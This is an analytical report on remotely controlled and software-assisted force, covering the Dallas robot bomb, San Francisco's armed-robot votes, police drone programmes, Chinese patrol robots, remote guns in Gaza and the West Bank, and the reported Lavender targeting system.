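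The robot spared officers a dangerous walk down a hallway, but it did not reduce the number of people whose cooperation the police needed. Borchardt, Hertel, the officers who built the bomb, Gordon and Brown all took part in the killing, more people than a rifle shot would have required. Several of them could have stopped or delayed it, and Hertel briefly did, though he objected to the danger to his team and the risk of an escape, not to killing Johnson.

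Responsibility was also easy to establish. The Washington Times reported that Brown said "I approved it" on national television. Blair, an expert quoted by PBS, compared the operation to a police sniper's shot, where the officer is responsible for firing and the commander for giving the order.

A Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018. The use of a robot did not prompt the review, since grand juries there must examine all police shootings, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The decision did not explain when police may kill by remote control, and outsiders had little evidence to check it against. Officials withheld ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). The broadcaster WFAA requested the whole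 investigation that October, and the Texas attorney general ruled in its favor, but it received few records for more than a year after the ruling.

### What the law on deadly force asks

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court counts a killing by police as a seizure. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned an officer who shot an unarmed 15-year-old fleeing with a stolen purse and ten dollars. The Court rejected the old rule that police could kill a fleeing felon as a last resort, and required a threat to the officer or others. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test of whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have used the same force. Judges must allow for split-second decisions, and police need not choose the least forceful method that would work.

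Wanebo argues that this test rests on the assumptions that officers decide in an instant and that they are fairly close to the target and can see him. A robot's operator usually has time to decide, and can kill around a corner from a safe place. But the robot changes only some of the facts that a court would consider.

| What a court considers | What changes when police use a robot |
|---|---|
| How serious the crime was | Nothing |
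| Whether the suspect immediately threatens officers | The threat shrinks if officers can stay out of range |
| Whether he immediately threatens anyone else | Nothing, unless the robot can shield or rescue them |
| Whether he is resisting or fleeing | Nothing about his conduct, though police may be able to wait longer |
| How long officers had to decide | Usually much more time |

The police argument for robots starts with the danger to officers. Police1's *Defusing police use of ‘bomb robots’* asks whether officers must endanger themselves to use deadly force. *Graham* contains no such requirement. *Was using the Dallas robot bomb legal?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that legality depends on the danger, not the weapon. Police may use a rifle or a robot if they reasonably believe that someone is about to kill others and that they must kill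 him to prevent it.

Using a robot from a distance can also save the suspect's life. An officer who faces a raised rifle may have to fire at once, but a robot's operator can wait because only the machine is at risk. Wanebo describes a standoff with an armed man lying in a dip in an open field. In the seventh hour, police distracted him with loudspeakers and a low-flying helicopter, drove a robot up behind him and took his rifle with its claw. He soon surrendered.

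The operator's safety may also weaken the legal reason for killing. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police’s ‘Bomb Robot’ Raises Sticky Questions*, points out that the law assumes human decisions about immediate threats, and asks what that means when the police are far away. Whether a threat is immediate depends on who is in danger. If a gunman is shooting hostages, the operator's own safety is irrelevant, because the hostages may die in the next minute. If he threatens only officers who could move back behind a wall, the threat is much harder to call immediate. The objection is therefore strongest when police have already surrounded a lone suspect.

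Dallas came close to that situation. Verdict's *What's the Matter With “Bomb Robots”?* (2016) asked, five days after the killing, whether anyone was in imminent danger when police decided to kill Johnson. Wanebo concludes that the killing was lawful, but he relies heavily on Johnson's claim to have planted bombs. Wanebo writes that if the danger had been limited to the hallway and the weapons Johnson carried, Johnson would not have been an imminent threat when he died, although he could quickly have become one again.

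Johnson had not planted any bombs, but police had good reason to believe him when he said he had, since he had just killed five officers. Wanebo still calls the decision reckless, because the blast could have set off explosives on Johnson's body and it killed the only person who could have told police where any planted bombs were. He considers waiting, since Johnson was trapped and bleeding, but rejects it because Johnson could have picked his moment to charge or to trigger a bomb. This argument against waiting is fair in this case, but it would be too permissive as a general rule, because many barricaded suspects could say they have a bomb.

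Wanebo proposes that courts examine a use of force more closely whenever officers had time to think. Courts would ask how long the officers had, whether they considered workable non-lethal methods, whether the situation was still changing, and whether the suspect was an imminent threat or only in a position to become one. Police count the extra time robots give them as an advantage, but under this proposal it would also make a killing harder to justify. The Supreme Court took a step in this direction in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), when it rejected some lower courts' practice of judging only the moment of the threat and ignoring what led up to it.

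The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* raises a separate objection, that robots make lethal force more likely because they let officers kill impersonally, from far away. This is plausible, but Dallas is poor evidence for it. The team had been under fire in the same building for hours, and Gordon, who had talked to Johnson longer than anyone, still thought the killing was right. Afterwards he went to look at the body and thought, "this is just a guy".

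### San Francisco's two votes

Dallas police devised their method in one night, and the public learned of it after the explosion. In San Francisco, the public found out beforehand because of California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which became law in September 2021. According to a summary by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the law requires police to obtain approval, by ordinance, of a policy for using certain military-style equipment. The local governing body votes on the ordinance, and police must publish a report on the equipment every year. The local news site 48 Hills (2024) credits this disclosure requirement with bringing about the hearings on armed robots.

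The policy the police submitted covered remotely controlled ground robots, including bomb-disposal machines. According to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022), the draft allowed deadly force when the risk of death to the public or officers was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available". This kept the legal requirement of an imminent threat, but the rest of the wording is muddled. It weighs a risk against an option and doesn't make clear whether police would have to try anything else first.

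As a safeguard, supervisors added a rule before the vote that only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorize a robot to kill, Government Fleet reported. The officers who would arm and drive the robot could still refuse. The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. Chief William Scott called robots "a last resort option" in the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

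Opponents protested outside City Hall, and on 6 December the board banned police from using robots for deadly force and sent the matter back to a committee. The vote was unanimous according to the Associated Press's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022), but EFF, a digital-rights group that had campaigned against the policy, reported it as 8 to 3. The rest of the equipment policy went ahead with the ban included, according to *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, a press release from Supervisor Dean Preston, who led the opposition. The policy took effect on 22 January 2023.

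The ban appears to remain in force in late 2026. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Use of Equipment Policy* (2023) limits each item to its listed uses, so police would need the board to add killing to the uses listed for robots. The board could do that by an ordinary vote. AB 481 does not forbid armed robots, so another California city could also allow police to use robots to kill. The department had 17 ground robots when it reported on 2025. Outside training, it deployed only Throwbots, small robots that officers can throw into a building. It used them seven times and reported no injuries or violations.

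### Remote control mistaken for autonomy

Much of the press coverage treated San Francisco's machines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard (2023), in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, cites a *Wired* report that the proposal included robots able to use lethal force "without human intervention". He found no evidence for this. The phrase "killer robots" contributed to the mistake, because campaigners had long used it for weapons that select their own targets, and opponents in San Francisco applied it to remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots.

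The difference between remote control and autonomy matters to anyone drafting a rule. A ban on autonomous weapons would have permitted the Dallas killing, because officers made every decision about force, whereas San Francisco's ban would have prohibited it. Arguments that software cannot tell an attacker from a bystander do not apply to either city's robots, but arguments about the operator's distance and weak oversight do.

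### Armed robots since 2016

American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas, according to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. Federal agents had armed a robot before Dallas, strapping a shotgun to an early police model during the 1992 Ruby Ridge standoff in Idaho. Wanebo could not establish whether the robot was able to fire the shotgun, and the agent in charge later called the decision to arm it an "oversight".

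No further killings have followed, but the law has done little to prevent them. San Francisco's explicit ban is unusual, and the Policing Project warns that little prevents a department from deploying an armed robot where no regulation exists. States can also permit armed police robots by statute, as North Dakota did in 2015 when it allowed police drones to carry stun guns.

The Policing Project recommends a moratorium that would go further than San Francisco's ban. At least until a task force had studied the risks, police could not arm a robot against a person, use one in a way likely to injure someone, or threaten anyone with one. The moratorium would also cover less-lethal weapons. Some supporters see these as the best reason to have police robots, because an officer at a safe distance could use an irritant where one at close range might have fired a gun. The Policing Project acknowledges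 that argument but considers the risk unreasonable while police oversight is weak and the law shields officers from liability.

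## Police drones and patrol robots run from a control room

Armed police robots are still rare in the United States, but unarmed drones have become ordinary equipment. Their use is changing fastest in drone-as-first-responder programmes, in which police keep drones on rooftops around a city and fly them from a control room to emergency calls, often ahead of the patrol car. *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre linked to the US Justice Department, lists staff shortages and slow responses among the main reasons for starting a programme. In New Orleans, the average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023.

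These drones mostly carry cameras, not weapons. They still affect the state's power to coerce, because police have to find people before they can compel them to do anything.

### From the emergency call to the officer's arrival

Chula Vista, a city south of San Diego, started the country's first such programme in 2018. A San Diego Union-Tribune report, republished by UAS Vision as *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program*, describes how it works. A pilot sits in front of a wall of screens at police headquarters and listens to live 911 calls, while a map marks each caller's location. If a drone might help, the pilot launches one, sometimes before a dispatcher has assigned the call. The drone climbs to between 200 and 300 feet, flies to the address and streams video to the pilot and to the phones and car computers of officers on their way.

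The pilot then tells the officers what to expect. In 2019, witnesses reported a man waving a gun. A drone reached him in about 90 seconds, and the pilot saw him use the object to light a cigarette before officers made contact. If the pilot finds that a crashed car has driven off, the department may not need to send anyone. Otherwise, officers deal with the people at the scene while the pilot watches through the drone's camera. The drone flies back when the call ends or its battery runs low, and the department adds the flight to a public map.

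Dallas, where police used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman in 2016, began a programme of this kind on 20 May 2026. Its pilots are police officers who fly drones from eight docks on fire station roofs, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. They send drones to nearly every vehicle collision within range and decide for themselves which other calls to answer.

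### Chula Vista's results

The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) had counted more than 25,000 drone missions by 8 May 2026. The drone arrived first on 17,170 of them, after 97 seconds on average. Patrol officers did not need to respond in 4,629 cases, and the drone contributed to 4,138 arrests. The department compiled these figures itself.

The 97-second average excludes flights on which a patrol car arrived first. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives a broader average of four to five minutes for drones answering 911 calls, against six to nine minutes for officers. If both drone averages were timed from the same point and drawn from the same calls, the excluded flights would have taken roughly nine to twelve minutes. That is implausibly slow for aircraft based a few miles from any address in the city, so the department probably starts timing later for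 the 97-second figure, perhaps at launch. For the most urgent calls in 2024, Government Technology reported about 3.5 minutes by drone and nearly 8 by patrol car, a lead that is still useful when someone has reported a gun.

The calls closed without an officer amount to about 18 percent of missions. The share was higher at first, at 24 percent (589 of about 2,500) in the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020). Cincinnati's police report a similar 21 percent, but according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, their chief of staff gave that figure at a conference session sponsored by the drone manufacturer Skydio. These percentages don't measure how many officer-hours a department saved, because some of the calls might have waited for hours or received no visit even without drones.

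Chula Vista's 4,629 calls over seven and a half years come to fewer than two a day, in a department that had 270 sworn officers when the Justice Department's COPS Office described it. The department flew about 360 missions a month between March 2022 and July 2024, but only about 230 a month after that. Chula Vista's mild weather suits drones, so a city with more snow, rain or fog could expect to fly them on fewer days.

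### What software does already

Software can handle most of the flying. The choice of whom to watch, and what to do about them, remains largely with people.

| Function | What software can do | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Send a drone when a gunshot sensor or an officer's body camera gives a signal | Listen to the call and decide whether to launch |
| Navigation | Plot a route around buildings, terrain and altitude limits | Take manual control when necessary |
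| Tracking | Follow a vehicle and read its licence plate | Choose whom to follow and interpret the video |
| Return | Fly home on a low battery or a lost signal, and land in the dock | Check that the drone is fit to fly again |
| Response | Pass the video to officers | Decide whether to send anyone, and whether to arrest or use force |

No single department uses everything in the middle column. Chula Vista owns a drone that can launch, navigate and return by itself, but pilots fly its main response aircraft. Police in Miami Beach, Florida, have been testing a system for traffic stops. When an officer asks for backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and a drone takes off and flies there without a pilot at the controls. CJTTEC found that pilots still flew most of the city's missions manually.

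Automatic launch removes one chance for a person to refuse a flight. A Chula Vista pilot can decide that a noisy party does not justify a camera overhead. When a sensor launches the drone, whoever set the rules has already made that decision, and the pilot can only call the drone back.

### Aviation rules and the number of pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires a drone's pilot to keep it in sight, so police need a waiver to fly drones across a city from a control room. In April 2025 the agency replaced its slow, individually argued applications with checklists that departments send by email. More than 1,000 public safety agencies, including some fire departments, had obtained the new waiver by February 2026, compared with 976 approvals in the previous seven years, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026).

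Most applicants choose the version for flights no higher than 200 feet or close to a building, where a drone is unlikely to meet a helicopter. The other version allows flights up to 400 feet but requires equipment that detects aircraft.

The FAA waivers let a pilot fly a drone beyond sight, by hand or with software, and the standard version assumes one pilot for each drone. The Appeal, a news site critical of policing, overstated what the FAA approved when it described them as waivers "to operate autonomous surveillance drones". Holding a waiver does not mean that a department has started flying. The FAA's *Public Aircraft Public Safety Operation CoW COA FAQ* calls drone as first responder "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations".

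The number of drones that one pilot may oversee is nevertheless rising. Early programmes used a pilot and a visual observer for each drone, as officers from Elk Grove, California, recall in Police1's *What is the biggest change coming to police drone operations*, so flying four drones would have taken eight people. By March 2026 the FAA had allowed 13 police and sheriff's departments and one power utility to have a single pilot oversee up to four Skydio drones, DroneXL (2026) reported. New York, Las Vegas and San Francisco were among them. Pilots may oversee fewer drones than the waivers allow on an ordinary shift. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports a ratio of one pilot to six drones for a private security company.

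A pilot flying four Skydio drones sees them all on one map, with live video from each. Software plots the routes, and the pilot can take manual control of any drone with one click. If a helicopter approaches, the pilot can pause, lower or recall the whole group with a single command. The pilot can also send a fresh drone to replace one with a failing battery, or answer a second call before the first has ended.

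The FAA approves such drone-to-pilot ratios on aviation grounds. Zoldi reports in *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* that applicants must show that adding drones does not make a collision or an injury on the ground more likely. That is separate from whether the pilot can still judge what the people below are doing. A pilot who divided attention equally between four scenes would watch each for 15 seconds in every minute, and might easily miss a man lighting a cigarette with a lighter that looked like a gun. Officers would then arrive expecting a firearm.

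A general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight may eventually replace some of this case-by-case approval. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the rule, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, and the draft went to White House reviewers in July.

### The argument over surveillance

EFF, the digital-rights group that opposed San Francisco's armed robots, objects that drones film backyards, roofs and windows that an officer on patrol would rarely see. In leaked footage, a San Francisco police drone films people for minutes without their noticing. EFF also warns about what happens to the video later. Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to police, has added plate reading to its drones, so a flight to an emergency could also record the plates of cars along the way.

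Critics also dispute the claim that police reserve drones for emergencies. EFF cites an analysis of Chula Vista's flights that found many responses to loud music, mental health concerns and homeless people. The police department's own early data partly support this finding, as disturbances and psychological evaluations made up more than half of deployments by 2020. Some of those calls may have been urgent, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a police spokesman's statement in 2026 that "we only use them for high-priority calls".

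Chula Vista's police answer that drones shorten response times, save lives and spare people unnecessary encounters with officers, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). The 2019 cigarette lighter case is a good example of avoiding an unnecessary encounter. The department also says it does not use the drones for general surveillance and that pilots may point the camera down only when the drone is above the scene of a call. Its public map includes a short explanation of every flight.

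The map lets residents check where a drone went, but not what it filmed. Arturo Castañares, the publisher of La Prensa San Diego, sued the city for drone footage under California's public records law. After about four years of litigation, a court ordered the city to hand it over and pay his legal fees. The police case for sending a drone is strongest when someone reports a weapon, because better information can prevent a shooting. It is much weaker for noise complaints, where a drone saves a car journey but puts a camera over the neighbours' gardens.

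### Drones with less-lethal weapons

North Dakota was the first American state whose law allowed armed police drones. Representative Rick Becker introduced a bill in 2015 that would have required warrants for drone surveillance and banned all weapons on police drones. After police lobbied against the weapons ban, legislators narrowed it to lethal weapons. Police drones may therefore carry stun guns, tear gas and rubber bullets, which the ban does not cover, and the law sets no rules for their use.

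Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, came closer to building such a machine. On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, it announced that it was developing a drone with a Taser. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed placing the drones in schools and other public places in case of an attack. They would have been remotely operated, with a person deciding whether to fire.

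Axon's ethics board of outside experts had voted 8 to 4 a few weeks earlier against even a limited police trial. The company decided to announce the much larger school plan without consulting the board. Axon paused the project within days, but nine members still resigned. They objected to the constant surveillance the plan would bring into schools and argued that there were less harmful ways to respond to mass shootings. The board had no power to stop the company, and its members' main leverage was the embarrassment they could cause by leaving.

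In 2025, Florida funded a trial in schools of drones from Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company. The drones can spray an attacker with an irritant or fly into him. Their remote pilots work for the company, so private employees control the use of force inside a public school.

EFF opposes any weapon on a police robot, including less-lethal and remotely controlled ones. It argues that an officer on the scene can usually see more chances to calm a situation than a remote operator can, and may feel more empathy for the person about to be hurt. But a drone pilot may sometimes have a better view than an officer crouched behind a car. EFF also expects police to start using weapons bought for emergencies at protests. This concern has some support from India, where police in the state of Haryana used drones in February 2024 to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi.

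### Patrol robots in China

Chinese police have shown many ground robots in public, but the most striking claims about what the robots can do often come from their manufacturers. The RT-G, a large rolling sphere made by Logon Technology, appeared with officers on the streets of Wenzhou in December 2024. Its maker says it can travel at 35 kilometres an hour, on land or water, and carry a net gun or tear gas. The published videos showed it rolling alongside a police patrol. In early 2025 a humanoid robot made by EngineAI walked with police in Shenzhen, wearing a reflective vest and waving to passers-by. These outings give little evidence that either robot could replace an officer.

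Robots with more mundane jobs, such as patrolling, are closer to routine use. AnBot, developed at China's National University of Defense Technology, began patrolling Shenzhen's airport in 2016. It could follow a route by itself and send pictures to security staff. It also had an electric-shock device that a person could trigger remotely. Press reports described the patrols as regular work, but the presence of the device doesn't show that anyone used it on a traveller.

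In December 2025, police in Hangzhou put a traffic robot at a busy junction. It signals in time with the traffic lights, detects riders and pedestrians who break the rules, and tells them through a loudspeaker to move back. A person still has to stop anyone who ignores it. State media presented this as a trial, although the robot was already working in real traffic.

Much of the information about these machines comes from their manufacturers and state media, which both have reasons to advertise success. The better-supported uses are watching, warning and directing people, which do not require the robot to decide whether to use force.

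Ground patrol robots have been less impressive in the United States. New York's police tried a Knightscope K5, a wheeled robot with cameras, in the Times Square subway station from September 2023. Officers accompanied it on its rounds, and the city ended the trial after a few months.

### Work that still needs officers

Drones reduce the number of people needed to look for someone, follow him and decide which calls need an officer on the scene. They also let a wider range of people do this work. Chula Vista's first drone pilots included officers on light duty who could not work in the field, according to Western City, a magazine for California's city governments. Cincinnati's police department gained coverage partly by moving some patrol officers off the street and into drone duty. By March 2026 it had 25 drones covering about 90 percent of the city.

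Officers on the ground, rather than drone operators in the control room, carried out the 4,138 arrests in which Chula Vista's drones played a role. Even an armed drone could not do most of the work of an arrest, because a standard Taser discharge lasts about five seconds, after which somebody has to handcuff the person, search him, take him to a cell and guard him. Chula Vista's acting chief, Dan Peak, told the Union-Tribune that "you still need a real police officer to show up on scene" for emergency calls.

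Policing crowds takes even more people. A drone can drop gas on a march, but it can't hold a street once the gas clears or detain people who refuse to leave. Besides drones, Haryana's police relied on concrete barricades and large numbers of officers.

Better surveillance can still make a small force more effective. Suppose a government has 50 officers it trusts and wants to arrest ten protest organizers in a city. Searching for them may take the officers days of asking questions and watching houses, and neighbours may warn the organizers. If two drone pilots can follow all ten from the air, the officers can go straight to each address. The government still needs people willing to make the arrests, but it needs fewer and can choose the most loyal. DroneXL has reported New York police drones flying directly over protest crowds, though filming a march is very different from carrying out a campaign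 of arrests.

Remote operation also changes how officers can refuse orders. A drone pilot told to follow a protester could decline, or quietly point the camera elsewhere, much as Tunisian soldiers looked away from attacks on police stations in 2011. But the software records where the drone flew and what its camera saw, so a supervisor could discover the evasion more easily than if an officer had looked away on a dark street. Residents can use the same flight records to check on the police.

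## Remote guns and AI target lists in Gaza and the West Bank

American police mostly send out cameras from their control rooms, while Israel's army has connected control rooms to machine guns along the edge of the Gaza Strip. In the occupied West Bank, it has mounted remotely operated launchers above a street and a refugee camp. Soldiers choose the targets of these weapons. Israeli intelligence officers say that in the war that began in October 2023, software picked out people for the air force to bomb and officers approved the names in seconds. The army denies this. All these arrangements formally keep a human in the loop, but a soldier watching one man through a camera exercises much more judgment than an officer who approves names in seconds.

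### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel pulled its troops and settlers out of Gaza in 2005 and then guarded the boundary from its own side. Before the withdrawal, Gabi Ashkenazi, the army's outgoing deputy chief, said soldiers would lose the deep zone where they had been able to catch intruders. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* quotes his plan to make up for this by gaining time, with live pictures sent from the border to troops who would no longer be "sitting ducks" on patrol.

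The army called the resulting system See-Shoot, and its manufacturer, Rafael, sold it as Sentry-Tech. Egozi's *Automated border* described the system before the army had installed it. A camera sends its picture over a fibre-optic cable to an operations room. When soldiers there identify someone as an attacker, they activate a machine gun in a pillbox on the border and fire it over the same network. Because soldiers do the identifying, deciding and firing, the gun is remotely operated.

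The guns later went into service on towers along the fence, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*. Harris (2016), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, visited a spot where eight Hamas fighters had come out of a tunnel two years earlier. A camera and a machine gun stood there permanently, and soldiers in an observation room controlled both.

Published evidence on how often soldiers have fired these guns is poor. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) claimed that the guns had killed dozens of "Palestinian terrorists" but gave no source. It also claimed that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole boundary, with heavy guns reaching 2,000 metres and lighter ones 800. At those ranges, sixteen heavy guns could cover up to 64 kilometres, enough for the fence, but sixteen of the lighter guns that Aviation Week described would cover less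 than 26 kilometres.

The army took a broad view of who was a target at the fence. A senior Israeli official told Defense News, in remarks that Defense Industry Daily reprinted, that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". Under such a rule, operators identify targets largely by their location. This makes the operator's task easier, but the operator may not be able to tell from a camera image whether someone is planting a bomb or has strayed too close.

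On 7 October 2023 the guns failed in the kind of emergency they were built for. Hamas drones attacked communications towers, cameras and remote guns along the fence, The New York Times reported that week. Thousands of fighters and others crossed into Israel. Networked control had let a few soldiers watch a long boundary from a distance, but it also let an attacker disable the guns by cutting the connection, without facing those soldiers.

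South Korea has tried a similar approach on its border with North Korea. It deployed the SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot made by Samsung, partly because a falling birth rate was leaving the army with fewer soldiers for patrols, according to Defense Industry Daily. The robot's software detects and tracks intruders, so it does more of the searching than the Gaza guns do. Accounts have long disagreed about whether it can also fire by itself, although a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes in 2010 that it could not. The setting is also simpler, because almost nobody has an ordinary reason to walk through the demilitarized zone, while Palestinians live and farm close to the Gaza fence.

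### Launchers over Hebron and Al-Aroub

In 2022 the army put a different remote weapon in places where Palestinians live. In Hebron it stood above a roadblock on Shuhada Street, where protests are frequent, according to a Haaretz report that AURDIP reposted as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. The army called the installation a pilot and said it was examining approved methods of dispersing crowds. According to EurAsian Times, those methods did not include live bullets.

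A second installation overlooked the Al-Aroub refugee camp, where twin turrets made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter stood on a guard tower. *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (McNeil, 2022), an Associated Press report, describes how they work. Soldiers inside the tower watch a crowd through cameras, select a person and a type of ammunition, and can lock the turret onto a particular part of the body. The soldier decides whether to shoot, but software controls the exact moment. It tracks the target, calculates the shot from factors such as distance and wind speed, and lets the weapon fire only when the calculation is complete.

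The ammunition consists of tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army calls these "non-lethal", but Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem told McNeil that sponge bullets can kill, so "less-lethal" is more accurate. Smart Shooter advertises its equipment as increasing the "lethality" of small arms, so army policy, more than any technical obstacle, probably limits the guns to less-lethal ammunition.

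The army argued that the turrets keep soldiers out of danger, make them easier to supervise and let them aim at less sensitive parts of the body. Scharre, who drafted the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons, told McNeil that better aim and the absence of emotion could reduce violence, but he expected such systems to carry deadly weapons eventually unless countries agreed on rules. The accuracy argument is reasonable for sponge bullets but weak for tear gas, which spreads to everyone nearby. Residents of Al-Aroub said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and a shopkeeper said people had learned to keep their windows and doors shut.

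Residents of Al-Aroub also said that the machines fired without warning. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described almost nightly clashes in which soldiers stormed the camp while the turret fired gas up and down the hill. If his account is typical, the turrets added firepower to soldiers on foot rather than replacing them. In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro objected to the army testing a weapon on civilians and feared that soldiers might misuse it or outsiders might hack it, with nobody held accountable.

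### How officers described Lavender

At the fence and in the camp, a soldier at least sees the person he may shoot. Lavender, an Israeli intelligence program, was reportedly used earlier, when the army was deciding whom to look for. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an article for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two connected Israeli news outlets, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war.

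These officers said that in earlier wars the army marked only senior commanders for bombing in their homes. An officer had to gather evidence that the person was a commander, find his house and find out when he was there. After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people on 7 October, the army extended the policy to every member of Hamas's military wing. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

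According to the officers, the army fed Lavender information about known members of Hamas and of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program looked for characteristics they shared and searched for these in the rest of the population. It then scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that such a program could use signs such as membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. Changes of phone or address are poor clues in a war that has forced civilians to flee and share phones.

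Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. Such a program learns from confirmed examples of one group and a large pool of people whose status nobody has checked. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so its users can't easily measure how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter. Errors in the confirmed examples also carry over into its results. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants.

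Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people, but a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the number changed constantly with "where you set the bar". On days when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold. The figure of 37,000 therefore partly reflects the army's demand for targets and is not a straightforward estimate of how many militants there were.

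About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 mistakes. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody independently audited this internal check. The check would also be a poor guide to the accuracy of names added after officers lowered the threshold, because people with lower scores resemble known militants less closely.

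B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women. He could do this by listening to a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check would catch a woman using a militant's old phone, but not his brother or son using it, and B. said that phones passed between men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

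Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home. After a separate estimate of civilian deaths, the air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb if the target was junior. Two sources said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The sources disagree on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer said it went on for only the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officers received blanket permission to use Lavender's lists about two weeks in. The six accounts agree on the general method, but they can't establish how many strikes followed a 20-second review.

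### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claim in its response to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts before publication. It said it does not use artificial intelligence that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack.

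The army says its procedures require an analyst to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the likely harm to civilians. It denied setting acceptable civilian deaths by category or having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In June 2024 it added, in a statement quoted in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, that an authorized officer must also approve each target and that its data tools "do not generate orders for strikes".

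The army's statement is partly compatible with the accounts of the officers, who also described a system that produced names and a person who approved them. The statement sets out what the army's directives require, while the officers described what they did, and staff under pressure can ignore even a strict rule.

The army's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Abraham obtained a video of the lecture. The speaker said the army had used the tool in 2021 to identify Hamas missile squad commanders, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The army might have stopped using the tool before the war, but it didn't say so in its statement to the Guardian.

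### What later reporting has added

Much of the coverage repeated Abraham's findings without adding evidence, as Fortune (2024) did the day after he published. Shlomi Ben-Meir of CAMERA, a group that criticizes coverage of Israel, objected to the unnamed sources in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham co-directed. He argued that viewers cannot check anonymous testimony against particular orders or strikes, according to Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos*. This does limit what the testimony proves, although serving intelligence officers could hardly have given such details under their own names.

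Other reporters have independently supported part of the account. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for a December 2024 investigation. According to Diario TI's summary, the army raised the limit on civilian deaths in planned strikes from zero to 20 on 7 October 2023, cut it to 10 on 5 November, and required special approval for almost all such strikes by late January. B. remembered a limit of 15 that fell to five and then rose again. Both versions describe a general limit, which is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it did not assess civilian harm by category. In a report carried by NZ Herald and based on more than a dozen interviews, some people argued that automation had made it easier to produce long target lists that included low-level militants.

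+972 Magazine's 2025 investigation *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* draws on a military intelligence database of 47,653 suspected militants. By May 2025 the army listed about 8,900 of them as certainly or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry counted 53,000 deaths overall. The article counts the remaining 83 percent as civilians. Some were probably fighters whom the army had not identified by name, as its own sources acknowledged. The army did not dispute the figures in its first reply, but later called them incorrect. The total includes deaths from shelling, ground fighting and strikes on buildings, so it can't show how accurate Lavender was or how many people died because software misidentified them.

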